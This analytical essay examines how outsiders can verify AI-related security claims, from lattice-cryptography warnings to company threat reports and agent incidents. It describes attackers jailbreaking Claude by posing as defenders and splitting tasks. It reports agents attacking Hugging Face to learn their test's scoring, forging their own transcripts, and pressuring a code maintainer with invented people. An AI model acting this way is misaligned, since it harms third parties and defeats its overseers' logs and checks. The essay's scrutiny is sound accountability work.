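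Nobody could test the attack by running it, because the machine it needs does not exist, as Keegan Ryan, who forged Google's proof in April, told The Wall Street Journal. The attack on HAWK was much easier to test. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could watch it recover a key, as Green explained in July in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The faster attack on weakened AES was harder to check. Claude developed it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

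A computer-checked proof can shorten this work, but Green warned that its value depends heavily on how the theorem is worded. A valid proof may concern a slightly different problem from the one that protects real messages. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, likewise points out that formal verification does not establish what a result means for security. Expert reviewers are still useful for that, even when the mathematics is beyond dispute.

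CIRG has weaknesses as a reviewer. When it launched, Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) noted that its website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Some members also have commercial ties. Lyubashevsky works for IBM, which helped develop the algorithms behind both standards and so has an interest in their reputation, and Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a blockchain organisation. These ties matter little for the lattice papers, because any other cryptographer can read the papers and disagree, but they would matter more if the group were vouching for a secret result.

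There is no sign that it has done so for the discoveries behind the December warning. OpenAI and Anthropic say they consulted the US government but mention no outside reviewer. CIRG could provide that review without publishing the attack, by confirming which systems are affected and roughly what it would take to break one key. It would need access to the findings, which the two companies have restricted, and the freedom to publish unwelcome conclusions.

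### When to act without seeing the evidence

An organisation does not have to be convinced by a warning to act on it. Let p be the probability that the threat is real and would harm the organisation before its planned fix, L the loss it would avoid by acting now, and C the added cost of doing so. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C.

Equivalently, p has to exceed C/L. The more an action costs compared with the loss it prevents, the better the evidence has to be.

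Many organisations must already replace their encryption because of quantum computers, so for them C is only the cost of doing it sooner. US agencies, for example, must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

Suppose a hospital group plans to finish replacing its encryption in 2030 but could finish in 2027 by spending an extra $500,000 on overtime and early purchases. If attackers could break the old encryption in the meantime, stolen records would cost the group $20 million. Finishing early is worthwhile if p, the probability that attackers could do this, is above 2.5%. A manager who thinks the warning is probably exaggerated, and puts p at 5%, should still go ahead.

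A water company faces a harder decision. It has 40,000 sensors with encryption built into the hardware, and it had planned to keep them until 2040. Replacing them now would add $30 million to its costs and avoid a possible loss of $50 million, so replacement is worthwhile only if p exceeds 60%. An announcement that names no algorithm can hardly justify that much confidence about one company's sensors.

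The company still has a cheaper option. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA advised owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately. If doing so costs $1 million and would prevent $30 million of the loss, it easily passes the test.

| Decision | Added cost | Avoided loss | Worthwhile if p is above | Expected saving at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
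| Hospital group migrates three years early | $0.5 million | $20 million | 2.5% | $1 million |
| Water company replaces its sensors | $30 million | $50 million | 60% | $2.5 million |
| Water company isolates and monitors them | $1 million | $30 million | 3.3% | $1.5 million |

These figures are invented, and real ones would be much less certain, but the test helps avoid two mistakes. The first is including messages that attackers have already copied in the avoided loss, since new encryption cannot protect them. The second is calculating the added cost without the risk of moving to newer methods that experts have had less time to attack. Anthropic has less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA than it did before its November results. CIRG therefore recommends combining methods based on different mathematics and designing systems so that their owners can replace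 any one method quickly.

Gongora, a professor at De Montfort University, argues that waiting for conclusive proof that someone can break our cryptography has never been sensible. That is right for the hospital group, but it would be a poor reason for the water company to spend $30 million. Even governments that agreed about the threat disagreed on the pace. The NSA wanted immediate acceleration. Whitehouse thought Britain's targets of 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for everything else were still sufficient, but that organisations that could move faster should.

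### False alarms, rumours and unequal access

The cost test deals with one warning at a time, but false alarms also affect how people respond to the next one. If the hospital group received 20 such warnings and only one was true, acting on all of them would cost $10 million and save $20 million. The group would get that benefit only if its staff took the twentieth warning as seriously as the first.

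The lattice papers had already drawn complaints. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called them a "complete NOTHINGBURGER that scared a bunch of people for no reason". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a copy before publication, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to others to reassure cryptocurrency owners. These complaints are fair criticism of how the news came out, but they are poor evidence about the later warning, which concerned different discoveries. Someone who had just learned to ignore stories about AI and encryption would have dismissed that warning when it came two days later.

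Anthropic did not start the rumours that caused much of the fear. By 28 November people were speculating that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. If NBC's source is right that RSA is unaffected, anyone who had hurriedly replaced it with a 256-bit elliptic curve would have moved to a weaker system. Peikert had warned on 20 November that uncertainty about what AI could do "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust". He wanted AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well, and CIRG later asked them to report what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they had spent. A list of systems that survived a serious attack would help people choose a replacement and would help attackers very little.

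Attempts to keep the secret could also be clumsy. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi recounts that the cryptocurrency founder Charles Hoskinson, who claimed to have been briefed on Anthropic's main lattice paper, posted a hash of its title on 29 November without adding a random value. Someone had worked out the title by the next morning.

Hoskinson's post also shows how unevenly the facts had spread. Some people in cryptocurrency knew about the lattice results before the public did, and Cloudflare knew something about the later discoveries that its competitors may not have. Head Topics reported that Bitcoin and the shares of cryptocurrency companies fell after the NSA's warning, so early knowledge could have been worth money, though nobody has produced evidence that anyone traded on it. Even members of Congress were seeking information. Two Democrats, James Walkinshaw and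 Bennie Thompson, requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials hours before the lattice papers appeared. Briefing cloud providers and browser makers first is sensible because they can protect many people at once, but it is harder to justify leaving a hospital's security staff to compare newspaper reports to find out whether RSA is safe.

Unlike a researcher who follows a 90-day policy, the US government and the two companies have also set no deadline for publishing the details, so there is no date on which anyone can test the warning. If nobody breaks a 256-bit curve by 2035, that might mean the threat was exaggerated or that the warning worked. Publishing everything now could be dangerous, but the finders could at least publish a hash of their papers and name a date or a stage of the migration at which they would release the papers themselves.

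If the weakness is in elliptic curves, the companies might be able to offer more immediate evidence. The best publicly known attacks on a well-chosen n-bit curve take about 2^(n/2) steps, so a 160-bit curve would take about 2^80, more than any published computation. Sceptics could generate several random public keys on such a curve and ask the companies for the matching private keys. Anyone could check the answers in a fraction of a second, and the answers would reveal little about the method. This test would not show how much computation an attack on a 256-bit curve would take, and it would fail if the new method helps only with larger curves or is still too slow at 160 bits. Rivals would also learn that there was something to find, but the NSA has already told them that.

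## Threat reports by AI companies

AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do and what the models do in response. When a company catches someone misusing its models, it may publish a threat report describing the misuse, the methods and the people it suspects. Readers can't reproduce such a claim as they could a software flaw, because it concerns past events on the company's own computers. The company also has conflicting interests, since a report of misuse is embarrassing but can also advertise how capable the product is.

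Anthropic's November 2025 report on a group it calls GTG-1002 started a long argument over how much evidence such a report should contain.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year. The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, a programming tool that can write code and run commands. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by its value to spies. It stopped at certain points for a person's approval.

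Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

The report makes four main claims, with very uneven support.

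| Claim | Evidence in the report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The group targeted about 30 organisations | The sectors they belonged to, such as finance and chemical manufacturing | Their names and countries |
| A handful of the intrusions succeeded | Descriptions of what Claude did inside some networks | The exact number, and any victim's confirmation |
| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | Request rates, two tables of tasks with times, and the ratio of data read to text written | Logs, prompts, and a definition of what the percentage counts |
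| A Chinese state body sponsored the group | None | The grounds for saying so |

The second claim needs more support than it may seem to, because Claude's records alone do not show that a break-in succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" a handful of intrusions but did not say how. If the victims had confirmed them, Anthropic could have said so without naming anyone.

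The report states the fourth claim, Chinese sponsorship, as fact and gives no evidence for it. In the accompanying blog post, Anthropic said it assessed this with "high confidence", again without giving reasons.

### What the percentage counts

Anthropic's main evidence for the degree of automation was speed. The blog post originally put the attack at thousands of requests per second. On 14 November, a day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the change at the bottom of the page. Anthropic deserves credit for doing so openly, but the original figure was perhaps a thousand times too high, and it was the best support for the report's most disputed claim.

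Even the corrected rate shows that software was sending the requests, since nobody can type several a second. It is much weaker evidence of how closely a person was supervising. At three requests a second, 5,000 requests take about 28 minutes, so an operator who checked every other step that day could have started a burst of that size with a single instruction.

The two tables of tasks give approximate times. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The AI's share of the total time in these examples could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

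That range does not quite match 80–90%, perhaps because Anthropic was counting something other than time. It has variously described the figure as a share of tactical operations, of total effort, of the campaign and of the campaign's tasks, and these shares can differ a lot. Suppose an attack consists of 20 tasks and a person does only two, choosing the target and approving the theft. The AI has then done 90% of the tasks and nearly all the hours of work, but the person has made the two most important decisions.

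None of these measures seems to include the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described that work as the hardest part of the system and the part that needed the most human effort, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. If several engineers spent two months on it, the human share of the work would be far above 20% for the first few attacks and would then fall with each new target.

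Anthropic's remaining evidence is that Claude took in a lot of data and wrote little text. The company interprets this as Claude analysing stolen files by itself instead of explaining them to someone. That is plausible, but an operator who pastes in a long file and asks for a one-line answer produces the same pattern.

### Criticism and replies

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses. He said the techniques it described were all standard ones that defenders could already detect, and concluded that the report contained nothing they could act on.

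Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, where the model had hallucinated, or how often people had stepped in. She asked for specifics, such as prompts, code samples and failures, so that defenders could learn from them.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. The usual reason for withholding indicators is that attackers abandon an address once they know defenders are watching it. That reason is weaker here because Anthropic had banned the accounts about seven weeks before it published, so the attackers already knew they had been caught. They may still have been using some of the same servers elsewhere, which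 would be a better reason for keeping the addresses private.

Klein's claim about automation was more cautious than the one in the report's headline. He said the operation was "not fully automatic" and that Claude did not move from mapping a network to testing it until a person had reviewed the results. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Klein also gave some of the missing evidence for blaming China. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets fit the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence but that he could not disclose all of it.

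Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that the attackers chose Claude. She would have expected a Chinese state group to build something in-house, where no American company could watch it, and suspected that the attackers wanted publicity. Anthropic's simpler explanation is that Claude was good at coding and at working independently. The attackers also took great care to hide where they were connecting from, which is hard to reconcile with wanting attention. Still, Saade's question about the attribution is fair, and the report does not answer it.

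### The House hearing

On 17 December 2025, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to two House subcommittees. His written statement, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), explains the attribution better than the original report did.

Graham said Anthropic's high confidence was based on technical evidence from the network the attackers used to disguise their connections, the match between the victims and known Chinese targets, and the attackers' work schedule, which had breaks for lunch and Chinese national holidays.

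The working pattern is the easiest of these to understand and probably the weakest. Several other countries share China's time zone, and anyone can work hours chosen to mislead. Regular hours suggest that the attackers had salaried jobs, but not that a state paid them, because a private contractor's staff also work regular hours. Neither Klein nor Graham named a holiday in these accounts. Naming one would give readers something to check, because Anthropic places the attacks in September and China's long National Day holiday only starts on 1 October.

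The choice of targets doesn't narrow down the suspects much either, since many governments would like to spy on technology companies and foreign ministries. The network evidence may be much stronger, particularly if it included servers that earlier investigators had tied to a Chinese group. But Graham did not describe it in enough detail for anyone to judge.

He repeated the 80–90% figure and gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. The estimate is nearly the same claim in different units rather than separate evidence. The operator would be one of eleven workers, or 9% of the workforce, which leaves about 91% for the AI.

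Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham replied that the attackers had disguised their connections, split the work into harmless-looking fragments and falsely claimed to be doing defensive testing. Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, asked whether a person or a program had found the attack, and Graham said that automated detection had prompted a human investigation.

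Dale Strong, another Republican, asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see when someone misuses an AI tool in this way. Graham was not familiar with what they could see. When Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, asked which part of the department he should thank for working with Anthropic, Graham offered to follow up. An agency that had seen the evidence could confirm the company's account, but Graham's answers did not identify one.

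Other people also overstated the claims when they repeated them. Brecheen spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction", though Anthropic had counted four to six critical human decisions per campaign. Magaziner described an attack on American organisations, while Graham's statement referred to foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop had earlier reported that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, when the company had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. Anthropic could have prevented most of this by publishing a list of targets by country and outcome, even without names.

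### What indicators could have settled

Beaumont and Easterly both criticised the report for saying too little, but the evidence they asked for would have answered different questions.

With the attackers' server addresses, possible victims could have searched their own logs, and security firms could have tested the overlap Klein described with earlier Chinese operations. Such indicators would have helped to check the claims about targets and intrusions, and possibly the claim about China.

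They would have revealed almost nothing about how much of the work AI had done. According to Anthropic, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, which Claude ran. A victim would see the same traffic from a scanning program whether Claude, a person or a simple scheduled script had started it. Only Anthropic's records show who gave each instruction.

Easterly's request is closer to what readers would need. Anthropic could publish a timeline for one unnamed target, showing when each human message was sent, how many actions Claude took before the next one, and which actions failed. The prompts that fooled Claude might help imitators, but this timeline would not. Readers could use it to count the human interventions themselves, although they would have to trust that Anthropic had not picked its most automated example.

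Outsiders can at least test whether such an attack is possible. As CyberScoop noted, researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework that used ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack. This makes Anthropic's account more believable, but it does not show that GTG-1002 automated 80% of its work rather than, say, 50%.

### The report of September 2026

Anthropic published a much longer report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including spying, fraud, propaganda and biological research. It includes much of what the critics had found missing the year before.

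| | GTG-1002 report, November 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | None | Server addresses, domains and names of malware for several groups |
| Number of accounts | Not given | Given for several campaigns to copy Claude |
| Sample prompts | None | A small sample of the techniques used to extract Claude's reasoning |
| Confidence | "High" in the blog post, with no level in the full report | "High" for the AI laboratories it names, with varied wording elsewhere |
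| Victims | Described by sector | Mostly described by sector or region |
| Outside confirmation | None | Support from Microsoft and a research group in two cases |

The outside support is uneven too. In one case, a Russian-speaking spy broke into the systems that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and used them to send malware to guests' devices. Microsoft had published its own report on this method in July, which is good evidence that the attacks took place but doesn't show what Claude contributed to them. Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" that links the spy to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. This is a more modest claim than the one it made about GTG-1002, and readers can look up the reporting.

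The best-supported case is a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, tipped off Anthropic before the company began its review. The project also had evidence that did not come from Claude's records, and it independently confirmed who was involved. The two investigations were not wholly separate, though, because Anthropic had learned from the tip where to look and what to expect.

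In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. Anthropic listed web domains, a server address and the names of the apps, and gave the more sensitive indicators to Apple and Google. Either company could contradict Anthropic's account, whereas Anthropic had not named who privately received the GTG-1002 indicators.

The report discloses less about automation. One criminal gang stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all of the work. The victims could confirm the number and speed of the thefts, but they would have to trust Anthropic about how much the agents did. In its summary of trends, Anthropic places its cases on a scale from ordinary conversation to attacks that ran for days with little supervision, which is probably more honest than giving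 a single percentage.

It also calls the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than "high confidence" but may only be loose wording. If Anthropic has become less sure, it should say so in the original report, as it did when it corrected the speed.

Anthropic warns that it chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show typical misuse. In a separate, broader study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, which makes them more visible, but the sample still contains only accounts that Anthropic caught.

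The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic's latest claims "cannot be verified". That complaint was reasonable about the GTG-1002 report, but it is too sweeping for the latest report, which lists servers that anyone can search for in their own logs.

### Claims that Chinese companies copied American models

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported a different kind of misuse, the distillation of their models without permission. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one, and companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The three companies complained that others were sending their models huge numbers of questions and saving the answers for this purpose.

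Fox News described the first two disclosures, and the third comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Date | Whom it blamed | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 February | DeepSeek | Use of third-party routers and other means to get around regional limits |
| Google | 12 February | "Private-sector companies" | Campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts |
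| Anthropic | 23 February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |

OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a House committee. Google's Threat Intelligence Group described the culprits in terms that could fit thousands of firms, so its warning was hard to dispute but gave readers little help in checking it. Anthropic named three companies and gave figures, which put it at more risk if its claims were wrong.

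A reader who accepts such an accusation has to believe that the accounts sent the questions, that a particular company controlled the accounts, and that the company trained a model on the answers. A count of exchanges supports only the first of these claims. A rival might also send many questions to compare the two models' performance. That would take far fewer than 16 million questions, but at a smaller scale the two uses would look similar.

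None of the three companies Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Some earlier evidence came from outside Anthropic. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it had a stake in the matter.

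Other people then repeated the accusations, which made the evidence look broader than it was. In written testimony to the Senate in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner supported a passage on the subject by citing three documents, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Toner 2026). She was open about her sources, but her testimony is not a fourth independent source, because the passage relies on those three documents.

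According to PC Gamer, a White House memo that month also stated that the government "has information indicating" that entities based mainly in China were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. The Chinese Embassy called the accusation "pure slander". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot in June of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

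### What the government advisory added

The government published its most detailed statement on 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's long report. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The Stack's *CISA, FBI back up US AI labs' China distillation accusations* treated the statement as support for Anthropic and OpenAI.

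The agencies supported the companies' conclusion and went beyond what the companies had claimed in February. They added three Chinese firms to Anthropic's list, included xAI's Grok among the copied models, and listed which American models each firm had used and for what. For example, they wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a claim that an AI company would struggle to support from its own records.

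It is harder to tell whether the agencies added any evidence. Unlike the companies, they have sources such as intercepted communications and can compare reports from several companies, and their claim about the Chinese government may well rest on such evidence. But most of the details about models and requests are the kind that the American companies' own logs would show. The agencies list many models without explaining where the information came from, so outsiders can't tell what they checked independently and what they took from the companies. The only footnote in the section on DeepSeek cites the firm's own technical report, for a figure on training costs that the agencies consider misleading.

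The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September, while R1 had come out early in the year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and written the wrong dates. The error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it suggests that nobody checked the list very carefully.

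Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. Using that model is not a sign of fraud, so the list is slightly weaker evidence of fraud than its length suggests.

The advisory also describes signs of copying that AI companies can look for. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) mentions accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. These signs are useful to a company that can see its customers' activity, but they give the public no way to test the accusation. A legitimate business that runs automated jobs around the clock would also show some of them.

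### Anthropic's later figures

Anthropic's report, published two days later, contained more evidence than the advisory did about several of the same firms. It named seven Chinese laboratories, including five of the six the agencies had named. It omitted StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gave the number of exchanges it had observed for five of the seven, but over very different periods. Dividing each count by the number of days in its period makes the counts easier to compare, assuming that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

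| Laboratory | Exchanges observed | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot appears to have copied almost twice as much as DeepSeek in total, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times as high. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter periods because they were unusually busy, so neither ranking is reliable.

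Assigning each exchange to the right laboratory is also hard. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also passed along requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers serve many customers. An account therefore does not identify the company behind a request, and Anthropic must have relied partly on what the requests contained. Anthropic describes some of this content, such as a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags, but an outsider cannot check that Alibaba wrote it.

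One of Anthropic's accusations would be easier to confirm. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. It accuses DeepSeek of something similar. Moonshot's customers know what they typed, so Anthropic could show a few of them its copy of their requests and ask whether they sent that exact text to Moonshot and nowhere else. They would need to have connected to Moonshot directly, because many people reach these models through a routing service that could itself have forwarded the text. If they confirmed the match, these independent witnesses would show that Moonshot used Claude to answer its customers, though not that it trained Kimi on the answers.

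## Checking an AI incident when the company holds the logs

Most AI incidents have no independent witnesses like Moonshot's customers. The main record is usually a company's log of prompts, answers and commands, which may contain customers' private conversations and the names of victims who want to stay anonymous. Releasing a patch won't expose that log, and no outside finder has a copy to publish after 90 days.

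The company that holds the logs has the only record of much of what happened. It also investigates the incident and has a stake in the findings. This is why the argument over GTG-1002 was hard to settle.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands) attacked real organisations during security tests. Outsiders got much more evidence about these incidents than they usually get about misuse by customers.

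### The affected party's account

Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data, announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. According to Cyber Daily, it did not yet know which language model the agents used. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. Willison, a software developer who summarised OpenAI's timeline, says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement. Hugging Face had therefore published its basic account before it knew which company would be embarrassed by it.

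An affected organisation can see what reached its own machines. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The agents had reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, among other things. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had released. Dubach cautions that this does not rule out that the agents could have made one, or that they saw something else.

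Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs what instructions the agents had received or why they attacked. According to Fortune (2026), the company later published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to an earlier post and promised more within weeks. OpenAI's contributions to the 23-page report probably made it better informed but less independent than the July announcement.

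Hugging Face also has an interest in reporting that the damage was limited, since its customers want to hear that. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Either group could contradict the company's account, though perhaps only in private.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI held the rest of the evidence. At the end of July it let in METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

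OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

METR worked from a copy of the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. It also could not run new tests on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or the agents' later intrusion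 into the company's infrastructure.

METR also tested whether it had enough of the evidence. It started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

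OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. When METR repeated its test, it traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the larger collection. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that they covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board.

This test works because the board and the transcripts record the same events, so comparing them reveals a gap in one. It could not reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and both records came from OpenAI. Hugging Face provides a small outside check, since it reported cutting off the agents on 13 July and METR's transcripts show them losing access then.

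The extra visits changed METR's findings considerably. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had forged parts of their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would read the transcripts to see how they had solved their tasks, so they found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

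METR found forged entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious trials, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. A log is poor evidence of what an AI system did if the system can tamper with the software that writes the log.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and one of the two involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR warned that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. Using a competitor's model would have removed some of that doubt, but it would have required OpenAI to expose confidential transcripts to the competitor's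 system.

### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for a general description of the scope and terms of the work. It let METR publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the internal model.

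METR's main protection was a statement on the report's first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could withhold an important fact, but METR could still tell readers that something important was missing.

In its own report, published the same day, 26 August, OpenAI states that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR had not seen that report and did not check its claims, although it thought that one type of safeguard would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. METR's investigation is therefore not evidence for everything OpenAI wrote about the incident.

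METR's main finding, that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack, is well supported because thousands of messages and many transcripts are consistent with one another. Its exact counts are less certain because they depend on how a model classified the transcripts. Its account of the agents' motives is weaker still because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acted.

### When a company rereads its own logs

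Anthropic's experience shows that a company's first account can be incomplete. On 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set of relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The search had to rely on automated filters and Claude, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive.

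In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, although the logs had not changed. It had written that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It admitted that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

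The company published the full transcript of the incident it found most worrying, so others can now challenge the new interpretation. Publishing was easier than it would be in a case of misuse because the transcript came from a test rather than a customer's account.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR wider access than OpenAI did, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information. That is closer to the weeks or months METR thinks a full investigation needs, according to The Decoder.

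### Two organisations on one attack

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, itself ran the test behind the attack it reported in August, so it did not need to ask a company for the logs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

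Much of the incident happened in public. The maintainer had rejected the code, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules, so the basic facts had support from outside UK AISI and Anthropic. UK AISI could not yet say to what extent the model had believed its targets were part of the exercise.

Both organisations published analyses of that question on 23 October. UK AISI's analysis is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with the sensitive information removed.

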